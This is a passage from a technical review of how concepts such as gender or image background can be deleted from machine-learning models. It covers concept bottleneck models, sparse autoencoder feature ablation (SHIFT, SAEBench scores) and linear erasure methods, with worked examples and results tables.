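Removal alone helped PIP-Net a little and badly damaged the post-hoc model. Enouen and Galhotra attribute the difference to the number of concepts, since PIP-Net used 100 to 200 and the post-hoc model only 10 to 30. A language model marked more concepts for removal than the students did, and removing them lowered the post-hoc model's worst-group accuracy on birds to 2.5%. These results are compatible with the gains from pruning that Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured, because they pruned a few weights for one class, whereas the students removed every marked concept from the whole model. The outcome also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 15.8 points for the post-hoc model on birds.

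Ordinary retraining repaired much of the damage to the post-hoc model, partly by introducing new proxies. "Harbor" and "lake" dropped out of the five most important concepts for waterbirds, and "water" entered the top five. For landbirds, "bamboo" replaced "forest" and "tree". In the cat classifier, "bedroom" replaced "bookcase". The students had reviewed only the concepts the model was using, and the full list still contained hundreds of others that could replace them.

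Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, uses the marked concepts to identify misleading training examples. It records how strongly each image activates those concepts, then trains a classifier to distinguish the real pairs of activations and class labels from pairs with shuffled labels. It weights each image by η/(1 − η), where η is the classifier's estimated probability that the image's pair came from the shuffled set. A waterbird on land is rare in the real data but common after shuffling, so it gets a large weight. The method also mixes pictures of the unwanted concepts into images with low weights, then retrains the model on the result.

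The reweighting reduces the correlation between bird and background without eliminating it. For one student's choices, the average weight was 7.1 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.6 for the 1,057 on water. Landbirds averaged 1.1 on land and 2.9 on water. Weighting raised the share of waterbirds with a land background from 5% to about 39% and lowered the share of landbirds with one from 95% to about 88%. The two shares would be equal if the background were unrelated to the bird, which would require weights of about 15 for the waterbirds on land.

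CBDebug clearly made the models rely less on the background, but it didn't remove background information from their concept values. In the post-hoc model, it changed only the weights of the final layer, so a value such as "gull-like body" may still be higher when there is sea behind the bird. The 51.9% is also far below the same model's average accuracy of 73.6%.

### Deleting gender from an action classifier

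Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem with gender in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*. Their model classified photographs of people into 200 actions, such as frying or pedalling, using 1,976 automatically generated concepts, most of them objects or places. To find proxies for gender among these concepts, the researchers trained the bottleneck to predict gender and looked at which concepts had the largest weights. They included items of clothing, such as "a necktie" and "a blouse", but also "clay", "a mat" and "a goal", whose names give little hint of gender.

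Tong and colleagues measured *bias amplification*, which is how much more a model's predicted actions reveal about a person's gender than those of an equally accurate model with random errors. The original model scored about 8 percentage points. Removing the 46 concepts that a language model had rated as most biased and retraining the head did not lower the score. They think the new weights leaked gender through other concepts. Setting the removed concepts to zero without retraining lowered bias amplification by 0.3 points for those 46 concepts and by 0.5 for the 50 that best predicted gender, while accuracy fell by about 0.6 points.

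Training the head against an adversary that predicted gender from its output reduced bias amplification more. In one version of the model, bias amplification fell from 8.2 to 6.9 points and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 40.1%. This method also kept every concept, so it changed how the head used gender information without removing that information from the bottleneck.

These results matter for how one defines a successful deletion. In *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) define it as matching the model one would get by retraining without the concept's labels. They prove that, for a linear head, taking a concept out is equivalent to setting its value to zero and retraining. To avoid the cost of retraining, they approximate its result with a single step,

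> new weights ≈ old weights − H⁻¹g,

where g is the gradient of the loss after the concept's removal and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Their method extends *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models*, in which Hu, Ren and colleagues (2024) list privacy and misleading concepts among the reasons for such edits.

Matching a retrained model is a sensible goal for withdrawing faulty labels, but a poor one for stopping the model from using gender or the background, because the retrained models in both experiments still used this information through proxies. Even a perfect approximation of those models would use the same proxies.

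### A defence of leakage

Extra information in the bottleneck can be an advantage for corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that trying to remove all leakage makes bottleneck models impractical, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. If scales are not among the labelled concepts, a model limited to those concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles. The missing information is I(Y;X | C), which is what the image X reveals about the answer Y beyond the labelled concepts C, and it can reach the head only through leakage.

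He therefore defines a harmless kind, *benign leakage*. Suppose the representation of each concept i splits into a part C̄ᵢ that a correction overwrites and a remainder Rᵢ that it leaves alone, and let R be all the remainders together. Leakage is benign if two conditions hold approximately:

- **Sufficiency:** I(Y;R | C) ≈ I(Y;X | C). The remainders supply everything about the answer that the labelled concepts lack.
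- **Localization:** I(Y;C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), where the subscript −i means all concepts except i. The part that a correction overwrites adds as much about the answer as the true concept would add to the other true concepts.

Localization fails if the remainder duplicates a concept that matters for the answer, because the overwritten part would then add nothing new.

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss. It is the loss on the answer when every labelled concept has its true value and the remainders stay as the network computed them. If the head is flexible enough and corrections affect only the labelled parts, the lowest loss it can reach is

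> H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y;R | C).

The data fix H(Y | C), so reducing this loss means increasing I(Y;R | C), which is the sufficiency condition. He offers no similar proof for localization. He hypothesizes that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that encoding a concept a second time is unnecessary when training already supplies its true value.

One experiment supports this indirectly. During training, 22 units of an ordinary network were overwritten with true concept values, but the units were never trained to predict those values. They still came to predict the concepts with an average AUROC of 0.81, and correcting their values improved the network's accuracy.

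His main test used bird photographs with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. He compared a plain model, whose head he trained independently on true labels, with a hybrid model that had 500 unlabelled units beside the 22 labelled ones. The last row of the table gives the average number of each species' five largest weights that the model shared with a plain model. For the plain model itself, he compared the weights with those from a second training run with a different random start.

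| Measure | Plain model | Hybrid model with the added loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on species | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| AUROC for concepts | 0.939 | 0.937 |
| Shared top-five weights | 4.45 | 4.31 |

Without the added loss, the hybrid model shared only 2.01 of the top five weights, and correcting its concepts did not improve its accuracy. With the loss, corrections raised its accuracy, and it stayed more accurate than the plain model overall. This shows that leakage does not necessarily make a model impossible to correct. Results on several other datasets were similar, although on one with 717 types of scene, training also required randomly switching off 75% of the unlabelled units to stop them from memorizing the examples.

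The shared weights are weaker evidence that the two models reason alike, because many small weights can add up. For one photograph of someone frying food, Tong and colleagues found that 332 concepts contributed to their model's answer. The 307 smallest contributions together were about as large as the top eight, and removing those 307 changed the answer from "frying" to "cooking". The hybrid bird model is 26 points more accurate than the plain one, so its 500 unlabelled units must contribute a great deal, even if hardly any of them rank among the top five.

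### Corrections on unfamiliar images

The strongest evidence that leakage can make corrections unsafe comes from an earlier paper by the same researcher, *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025). It proposed that a corrected model should be at least as accurate as the best prediction from the corrected concepts alone, even on unfamiliar images. The researchers then added random noise to bird photographs and corrected the concepts.

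In a plain bottleneck model, correcting every concept made accuracy the same for noisy and clean photographs, because the head then received only values it had seen in training. A concept embedding model remained much less accurate on the noisy ones. Its vectors for noisy and clean images still differed clearly after all the corrections, so the noise still reached the head. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this *leakage poisoning*. A doctor using such a model might still get a wrong answer for a blurred x-ray after correcting every concept.

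Their remedy, MixCEM, builds each concept vector from a fixed part and a part that depends on the image. It multiplies the image-dependent part by 1 − H(p̂), where H(p̂) is the entropy of the concept prediction in bits. At a probability of 0.5 the factor is 0, so the image-dependent part disappears. At 0.9 it is 0.53, and at 0.99 it is 0.92. The method therefore depends on the model being uncertain about unfamiliar images. If the model is confidently wrong, most of the leakage remains.

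In his 2026 defence, Espinosa Zarlenga calls the safety concerns legitimate and doesn't try to disprove them, but he argues that learning misleading shortcuts is a problem for neural networks in general. That is true, but people choose bottleneck models partly to find and overwrite such shortcuts, which they cannot do with 500 unlabelled units. His added loss is also an average over the training data, so a low value is no guarantee for images unlike the training images. The defence therefore holds for corrections on familiar inputs, but the risk on unfamiliar ones remains unresolved.

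### Does a model that corrects well also delete well?

Correcting a concept can fix all of a model's errors even when deleting that concept changes none of its answers. Suppose a concept c is +1 or −1 and determines the correct answer. The labelled unit ĉ and an unlabelled unit u rely on the same visual evidence, so they are both right on the same 90% of images and both wrong on the rest. The head answers with the sign of 3ĉ + u. Correcting ĉ makes every answer right, because even when u is wrong the total is 3c − c = 2c, which has the same sign as c. Deleting ĉ leaves the sign of u, which gives the same answer as before for every image.

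The loss that Espinosa Zarlenga adds would discourage this head, because u contributes nothing once the true value of c is available. But no term in the loss removes the copy from u. If the head ignored u, it could only guess after ĉ was deleted, but retraining it on the remaining units would bring accuracy back to 90%.

His definition of benign leakage can also permit such copies. Suppose a model predicts a person's profession, and gender adds no information about profession beyond what the other labelled concepts provide. Both sides of the localization condition can then be zero even if the unlabelled units contain a perfect copy of gender. The definition guards against leakage of concepts that help predict the answer, but people often want to delete a concept because it should not affect the answer.

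None of his experiments deletes a concept, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. The two experiments that pruned misleading objects are the most direct evidence because they compared models with and without a residual, but they gave conflicting results about how much the residual matters. The noisy photographs show that information about an image can survive in concept vectors after someone has overwritten every concept, though the surviving information there was about noise. The gender experiment had no side channel, yet the retrained head still used other routes, and a model with 500 unlabelled units has many more of them.

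Running the missing experiment on the bird photographs wouldn't show whether deleting a concept removes the information. Every bird of a species has the same concept labels in this dataset, so anyone who knows the species can look up its wing colour. If the hybrid model still named the right species for 73.3% of photographs after a deletion, its answers alone would reveal the wing colour of those birds. A fair test needs a concept that varies among inputs with the same correct answer, such as gender within a profession.

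## Does switching off sparse autoencoder features remove a concept?

Unlike a bottleneck model, a sparse autoencoder has no list of concepts that somebody wrote before training, so a user who wants to delete gender has to look for features that seem to be about it and switch them off. This removes what those features contribute, which may be only part of what the representation reveals about gender.

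### What an ablation leaves behind

An autoencoder with n features splits a representation x into a sum:

> x = f₁(x)v₁ + … + fₙ(x)vₙ + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a direction of length 1, and fᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i, which is zero for most inputs. The vector b is the same for every input. The last term, ε(x), is the *reconstruction error*, which is whatever the other terms miss. Marks and colleagues trained their autoencoders to minimize

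> ‖ε(x)‖² + λ(f₁(x) + … + fₙ(x)),

where a larger λ pushes more of the activations to zero.

Ablating feature j subtracts its term from the activation, giving x′ = x − fⱼ(x)vⱼ, and leaves all the other terms in place. In SAEBench's deletion tests, Karvonen and colleagues compute the autoencoder's reconstruction error before the edit and add it back afterwards, so only the chosen features change.

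An ablation is a weaker edit than projecting out the direction vⱼ. A projection makes the component along vⱼ zero, whereas an ablation leaves

> x′·vⱼ = Σ fᵢ(x)(vᵢ·vⱼ) + b·vⱼ + ε(x)·vⱼ,

where the sum runs over all features except j. The directions overlap, so the sum is rarely zero. In return, an ablation changes nothing on inputs where the feature is inactive, while a projection changes almost every input.

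One reason a concept can survive is *feature splitting*, where a concept captured by one feature in a small autoencoder is spread across several in a larger one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an example in an autoencoder for Gemma-2 2B, a small Google language model. One feature was active on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on those starting with a capital "L". Deleting only the lowercase feature leaves the model able to represent that "London" starts with L. Gender could similarly split into one feature for "she" and another for "Mrs". Splitting does little harm if the user finds all the pieces, and pieces like these are easy to recognise.

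*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. The feature with the right name stays inactive on some inputs it should cover, because a more specific feature already includes the general concept. Suppose the word "short" has the representation x = s + t, where s and t are perpendicular directions of length 1 for "starts with S" and "is the word short". With a separate feature for each direction, both activations are 1 and the total is 2. A single feature with direction (s + t)/√2 and activation √2 also reconstructs x, with a total of only about 1.41, so the penalty on activations is lower for the single feature. The "starts with S" feature then has to stay at zero for this word, or the reconstruction would contain s twice. Deleting the "starts with S" feature therefore doesn't change the reconstruction of "short", which still contains s.

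Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one of them occurred only together with another, the autoencoder learned the absorbing solution. They then found absorption in Gemma-2 2B. One feature tracked "starts with S" well overall, with an F1 of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short". The feature for the word "short" pointed about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the main feature did, but its activation on this word was about five times the main feature's usual activation, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. That effect disappeared when they first removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction. They observed absorption in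 every language model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

The same could happen with gender. Since every mother is female, a "mother" feature could absorb "female", leaving the "female" feature inactive on some text about mothers. A user who inspected the "female" feature would see it respond to biographies of women and have no reason to suspect these exceptions.

Correlated features can preserve information about a deleted concept even when the autoencoder makes no such mistakes. Suppose a feature for "husband" is active in 20% of women's biographies and 1% of men's. Its name is accurate, and a user deleting gender might well keep it. If the dataset has equal numbers of men's and women's biographies, about 95% of those where the feature is active will still be women's.

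The reconstruction error can also carry the concept. Suppose one direction of the representation is +0.1 for every woman and −0.1 for every man, the representation's total variance is 1, and no feature covers this direction. An autoencoder that missed only this direction would lose 1% of the variance, which would count as an excellent reconstruction. Yet a linear probe could recover everyone's gender from the missing direction, even after a user had switched off every feature. Real errors can be much larger. One type of autoencoder that Mueller and colleagues trained on Gemma-2 2B missed about 22% of the variance.

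Whether a model uses the information in the error depends on the task. Marks and colleagues studied how Pythia-70M, a very small language model, matches verbs to their subjects. Removing the errors from its main running representation severely disrupted the model. But deleting a few important features destroyed its ability to choose the right verb even with all the errors in place, so the errors alone couldn't sustain that ability. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) maps the components that affect the answers of a profession classifier built on the same model, and some of those components are error terms.

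### Concepts spread over ten or more features

Mueller and colleagues tested how well features match concepts when the concepts are correlated. They needed to know every concept in each sentence, so they wrote a grammar that generated 382,884 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. Each sentence has a voice (active or passive), a tense (present or past), a sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and a domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science.

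They ran these sentences through Pythia-70M and Gemma-2 2B and trained several kinds of autoencoder on the representations. In some training sets, they correlated two concept values, such as positive sentiment and science, at levels from 0 to 1. The language models stayed fixed and the test sentences had no such correlations, so differences in the results came from the autoencoder's training data.

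For each concept, Mueller and colleagues picked the feature whose activation correlated best with the label on the training sentences, then measured that correlation again on the test sentences. Linear probes trained on the labels did much better than the best features. The probes and one kind of autoencoder, SpADE, remained fairly stable up to a correlation of 0.5 between the two concepts, then got worse. Most of the other methods also declined beyond that point, but the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from differences between pairs of representations, remained stable until the correlation between the concepts reached 1, where no method can separate them without further assumptions. Mueller and colleagues note that, in theory, two examples that break the correlation are enough to separate the concepts, but in practice the methods needed far more.

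To see whether each feature belongs to one concept, they trained classifiers to predict concepts from the features and recorded how much each feature mattered for each concept. A feature's *disentanglement* is 1 minus the entropy of its importance across concepts, so it equals 1 when the feature helps predict only one concept. A concept's *completeness* is 1 minus the entropy of its importance across features, so it equals 1 when only one feature is used to predict it. Disentanglement was high and completeness was low, so a typical feature mattered mainly for one concept, but each concept was spread across many features.

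For most kinds of autoencoder, a linear probe restricted to k features kept improving substantially until k was about ten. For the oldest kind, which uses a ReLU (a function that sets negative numbers to zero), the probe was still improving at 50. These are simple concepts in artificial sentences. A user who deletes the single best feature for tense would leave behind many others that help to predict it.

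Up to this point, the results suggest a laborious but workable procedure, which is to find all the features for a concept and delete them without touching anything else. The next experiment casts doubt on the second half. For each concept value, Mueller and colleagues found the feature with the largest estimated effect on a probe at the model's last layer. They set that feature to five times its highest activation in the training data, then recorded how the log-odds of every concept value changed. Their measure of side effects is

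> selectivity = |change in the target concept| / sum of |changes| in the other concepts.

The table shows the average selectivity, with the best single result in brackets. The correlation is the one in the autoencoder's training data.

| Autoencoder | Correlation | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.25 (1.16) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.25 (1.06) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.27 (0.74) | 0.25 (1.21) |
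| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.61) | 0.32 (1.01) |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.33 (0.85) | 0.30 (0.75) |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.62 (2.74) | 0.25 (0.98) |

The average selectivity of 0.3 is low partly because its denominator adds up many changes. A sentiment feature, for example, can disturb eight values across the other three concepts. If each value counts separately, a selectivity of 0.3 means that these values moved about 40% as much as the target on average. That is still a large side effect for features that had looked specific to one concept.

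The side effects hardly depended on the correlation in the autoencoder's training data. This may be because they arise in the language model, whose later layers may link science with neutral sentiment regardless of what the autoencoder learned. Consistent with this explanation, changing two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² between 0.93 and 1. The features did not interfere with each other, but each still affected several concepts downstream.

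Raising a feature to five times its maximum is also a much more drastic edit than setting it to zero, which keeps activations within their usual range and so probably has smaller side effects. Mueller and colleagues measured only the effects of raising features, so the table is a reason to watch for collateral damage from deletion, but it doesn't show how large that damage would be.

### Choosing gender features by hand

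Marks and colleagues tried deletion on a real classifier using SHIFT (sparse human-interpretable feature trimming). They trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's representations to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses from the Bias in Bios dataset. Gender predicts profession perfectly in this training set, so the classifier could learn to detect either one. They tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

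SHIFT has four steps:

1. **Find the features that matter.** Estimate how the classifier's loss would change if each feature dropped to zero, by averaging the gradient of the loss at ten points between zero and the feature's actual activation, then multiplying by the activation. This produced 67 features.
2. **Inspect them.** Look at the texts that activate each feature and the words it promotes, and decide whether it is relevant to profession. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including features that promote language associated with women.
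3. **Delete the irrelevant ones.** Set their activations to zero while the model runs.
4. **Retrain the classifier, if desired,** on the same biased biographies with those features still off.

The next table compares SHIFT with other methods. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, counting "nurse" as female and "professor" as male. Concept bottleneck probing classifies each text by its similarity to a list of named concepts. The two rows marked "best 55" use balanced labels, which SHIFT doesn't have, to pick the features or neurons with the greatest effect on gender.

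| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrain | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Best 55 neurons | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Best 55 features | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

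We can use the first two columns to calculate how much the classifier relied on gender. Let p be its accuracy on people who fit the training pattern (male professors and female nurses) and q its accuracy on those who don't. Profession accuracy is (p + q)/2 and gender agreement is (p + 1 − q)/2. For the original classifier, this gives p = 99.3% and q = 24.5%, a gap of about 75 points. SHIFT reduces the gap to 8 points, and retraining reduces it to 4.

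Human judgement matched the balanced labels on overall accuracy and did considerably better for the worst group. The researchers also tried inspecting neurons, but gave up because they found almost none interpretable.

A gap of 4 points shows that the classifier hardly uses gender, but the information may still be there, since nobody trained a new classifier to predict gender from what remained. The retraining step does provide some evidence. When Tong and colleagues retrained their bottleneck model after removing gendered concepts, the bias returned through other concepts. It didn't return here, even though gender perfectly predicted profession in the biographies used for retraining. Either the remaining gender information was weak, or profession had become so much easier to read that the classifier learned to use it instead.

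SHIFT can separate two concepts that always coincide in the labelled data because the autoencoders learned from general text, where some nurses are men, and because the people who inspected the features knew the two concepts were distinct. The quality of the features therefore depends on the correlation in the autoencoder's training data, which Mueller and colleagues varied, and not on the correlation in the classifier's.

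A follow-up, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), replaces the gradient calculation in SHIFT with a sparse linear classifier that learns directly from the features. On three language models, profession accuracy was similar to SHIFT's or slightly higher, and gender agreement stayed near 50%. The new method used fewer features and much less computing time, especially on large models.

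### Scores for automatic deletion

Inspecting 67 features for one classifier is slow, so Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated the procedure. They first used a language model in place of the human inspector. Its agreement with human ratings was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also developed a faster version that needs no inspector. It trains a linear probe for gender with weights w and ranks every feature by

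> (vᵢ·w) × (average activation for women − average activation for men).

The first factor is how far one unit of the feature moves the probe's score, and the second is how much more active the feature is for women. The test deletes the N features that score highest in absolute value. SAEBench later adopted this version.

*Spurious correlation removal*, or SCR, measures how much of the damage from a biased training set the deletion repairs:

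> SCR = (accuracy after deletion − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

All three accuracies are for predicting profession on balanced data. The human-guided deletion in SHIFT would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. SAEBench averages this score over four pairs of professions and four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews. For the reviews, the unwanted concept is the reviewer's sentiment.

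*Targeted probe perturbation*, or TPP, doesn't need a misleading correlation. It trains one probe for each of several classes, such as dentist and accountant, deletes the features for class i and checks the accuracy of every probe. If Aⱼ is the accuracy of the probe for class j and Aᵢⱼ its accuracy after the deletion, then

> TPP = average of (Aⱼ − Aᵢⱼ) for i = j, minus average of (Aⱼ − Aᵢⱼ) for i ≠ j.

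If deleting the dentist features lowers the dentist probe's accuracy from 95% to 65% and the other probes' accuracy from 95% to 93%, the deletion contributes 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28 to the score. The 2024 version used the largest drops instead of the averages.

Neither score tests whether the information is gone, because both reuse the old classifiers, which may depend on the deleted features even though a new classifier could work without them. A low SCR score can also mean either that information about gender remains or that the deletion damaged information about profession.

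The most recent figures come from *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), an audit of SAEBench. Chanin ran SAEBench's tests five times on a widely used autoencoder with about 65,000 features, trained on Gemma-2 2B, changing only the random seed between runs. The last column of the table gives the smallest difference between two single runs that we can trust is not due to chance.

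| Score | Features deleted | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 10 | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR | 500 | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP | 50 | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.345 | 0.039 |

Deleting 500 features therefore repaired about a third of the bias, far less than the 86% SHIFT achieved by deleting 55. The two results are not directly comparable because SHIFT worked on a much smaller model and could delete features from every layer, while SAEBench edits a single layer.

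Chanin also gives strong reasons to distrust both scores. When the tests deleted 500 features, both scores fell as the autoencoders received more training. He then built artificial representations from known features so he could measure how good each autoencoder was. A perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones when the test deleted ten features. With 500 deletions, better autoencoders tended to score worse.

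The fixed number of deletions may explain this. If a perfect autoencoder has one feature for the unwanted concept, deleting that feature removes the concept, and the other nine deletions can only do harm. An autoencoder that spreads the concept over ten features needs all ten deletions. A better test would vary the number of deletions and report the damage separately.

This also weakens a result from SAEBench, which compared autoencoders with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features. For most designs, SCR fell as the number of features grew, which SAEBench attributes to splitting and absorption. The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow features at the same time, generally improved with size. SAEBench's measure of absorption, which Chanin did not audit, also got worse with size for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. So larger autoencoders probably do scatter concepts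 more, but the SCR results add little evidence for this.

### Compared with linear erasure

The ranking formula shows exactly how deleting features relates to LEACE, the method that equalizes the average representations of two groups. Let δ be the difference between the average representations of women and men. Taking the average of the autoencoder's sum for each group and subtracting gives

> δ = Σ (difference in average fᵢ) vᵢ + difference in average error.

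The constant b cancels. Multiplying both sides by the probe's weights w turns each term of the sum into the score that SAEBench uses to rank that feature. Deleting the top N features removes the N largest terms, whereas LEACE makes the entire difference zero. The theorem on linear guardedness implies that some linear probe will beat a constant guess unless the remaining terms happen to cancel. So we can't expect an ablation to stop linear probes from detecting the concept, however well the user chooses the features. Ablation may sometimes remove nonlinear traces that LEACE leaves, since a feature's activation is a nonlinear function of x.

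None of these studies ran LEACE in the same test. For SHIFT, the omission is justified because gender and profession are the same label in the biased biographies, so erasing one would erase the other. Marks and colleagues point out that linear erasure requires labelled data in which the two vary independently. SHIFT has an advantage when no such data is available, or when nobody knows in advance what the classifier has wrongly learned.

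That reason doesn't apply to the automated scores, which use features chosen by a probe trained on gender labels. LEACE could use the same labels. Karvonen and colleagues said in 2024 that they wanted to measure autoencoders, not to improve on the best erasure methods. SAEBench compares autoencoders with principal components, the directions along which representations vary most, but not with LEACE.

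Indirect evidence favours supervised methods when labels are available. In the experiments on artificial sentences, probes identified concepts much better than features did, and Mueller and colleagues recommend supervised methods to anyone who knows which concepts they want.

### Deleting features while a model is still learning

People can also switch features off during training to stop a model from learning to rely on a concept. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation*. They fine-tuned language models on data that fit two rules, only one of which they wanted the models to learn.

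In the gender task, gender predicted the correct answer in the training data but not in the test. In the multiple-choice task, every prompt contained two questions, and the model had to learn to answer one and ignore the other. The researchers identified features for the unwanted concept and ablated them throughout fine-tuning. This eliminated the model's reliance on gender in the first task and produced the intended behaviour in 10 of 16 versions of the second.

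A small example shows why switching off a feature can work. Suppose a classifier's score is w₁f₁ + w₂f₂, where f₁ stands for gender and f₂ for profession. Gradient descent changes w₁ in proportion to f₁. If f₁ is zero for every training example, w₁ never changes, and the classifier has to learn from f₂.

This method has the same weakness as SHIFT. If gender also has a feature f₃ that nobody identified, its weight can grow as before, and it may grow faster because f₁ no longer explains part of the answer. This could explain the failures in the multiple-choice task, although a question is also a vaguer thing to delete than gender. Success here means only that the model didn't learn a new rule based on gender. Its existing representation of gender may be unaffected.

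### Does a deletion carry over to another autoencoder?

If a feature belongs to the model, another autoencoder trained on the same layer should contain a feature whose deletion has the same effect. But autoencoders initialized with different random numbers often learn quite different features. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) reduced this instability by tying each feature's output direction to the direction that determines when the feature is active. Their method also raised SCR on a small Pythia model, but on Gemma-2 2B it did so only when more than about 110 features were active at once. Chanin's audit is a reason to treat both results with caution.

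A more direct test is to delete a feature, delete its counterpart in another autoencoder and compare the effects. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, did this with DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into representations. Li trained five autoencoders in each of three settings, sampled 128 features from each autoencoder and paired every sampled feature with its match in each of the other four, giving 2,560 pairs per setting. Features were matched one-to-one between autoencoders so that the directions of the pairs agreed as closely as possible overall.

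For each pair, he deleted the two features separately and measured how the network's final output changed on 500 new images:

> output error = Σ‖second change − first change‖² / Σ‖first change‖²

He counted a deletion as carrying over if this was at most 0.25. That limit is fairly generous, because a second deletion that changed the output in the same direction but only half as much would just pass.

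| Network and layer | Features | Pairs that carry over | Features that carry over to all four others |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) | 368 of 640 |

Chance does not explain these matches. None of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed when Li paired features with autoencoders whose directions stayed random, or when he shuffled the matches among trained features. Some features are therefore properties of the network that any autoencoder of this kind tends to find. In the worst setting, though, seven out of eight features were not reproducible in this sense. The autoencoders there had an average of 552 features active at once, compared with 76 in the best setting, but the layer and the total number of features also differed, so it is unclear which of these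 was responsible.

Most of the features that failed had no equivalent in the second autoencoder, even as a combination of its features. Li tested whether the second autoencoder had split each original feature's content among several of its own, which no single match could reproduce. The test fitted a weighted sum of all the second autoencoder's features to the original feature and deleted that sum instead of the single match. The number of successes rose only from 304 to 345 in the worst setting and from 1,790 to 1,852 in the best.

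Similar directions also didn't guarantee that deleting two features would have the same effect. In the worst setting, 208 of the 512 closest matches failed. Two features can add the same direction but be active on different parts of an image, so deleting them removes different things. Comparing what they added at the edited layer predicted the outcome with at most 34 errors per 2,560 pairs. But in one case that persisted on new images, two features differed little at the edited layer, with an error of 0.18, and later layers enlarged the difference to 0.45.

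A failure to carry over from one autoencoder to another matters most when someone deletes a concept by removing a single feature. Deleting "the" feature for dogs from one autoencoder may be an edit that depends on the random numbers that autoencoder started from. Deleting a group of features could be more reproducible. One autoencoder might divide the information about dogs by breed and another by body part, so that no individual feature has a match but the two groups remove the same information. Li deleted features from the original autoencoder only one at a time, and too few of them had names to check whether matched features stood for the same object.

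## Is a suppressed concept gone, and can training make deletion complete?

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real network, so when a concept disappears from the output after an edit, it is hard to tell whether the edit deleted the concept or only hid it. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) avoided this problem by building a network so small that they knew what every feature contributed.

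The input is a list of 16 numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero 90% of the time and otherwise a random value between 0.2 and 1. The network compresses the list x into four numbers, h, and then tries to rebuild it:

> h = Ex, x̂ = ReLU(Uh + b)

Each column of the encoder E is the direction in which one feature moves h. The decoder has weights U and one constant b, called a bias, for each output. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Sixteen features can't all be at right angles in four dimensions, so their directions overlap, which researchers call *superposition*.

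Samanta and colleagues picked two features, A and B, and trained the network to stop outputting B while still outputting the other 15. To do this, they added a penalty on the square of B's output to the usual reconstruction error.

### Two features on one axis

In the clearest case, A and B move h in exactly opposite directions along the same axis, so an edit that deletes this axis deletes both features. When Samanta and colleagues applied LEACE to remove B, the average squared error on A rose from 0.0203 to 0.0440. Always answering zero for A would have given an error of 0.0413, so nothing useful about A survived. This doesn't contradict the theorem behind LEACE, which doesn't guarantee that any particular feature will survive.

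If the two directions only nearly coincide, a linear edit can keep one and delete the other, but at a price. Let u be the direction of A and v the direction of B, both of length 1, with cosine ρ between them. An orthogonal projection that deletes v shortens A's contribution to √(1 − ρ²) of its length, which is 44% at ρ = 0.9 and 14% at ρ = 0.99. To keep A at full length, the edit P has to satisfy Pu = u and Pv = 0. We can split u into a part along v and a part along a perpendicular direction s of length 1:

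> u = ρv + √(1 − ρ²) s

Since P deletes v, all of u has to come from s, which gives

> Ps = u / √(1 − ρ²).

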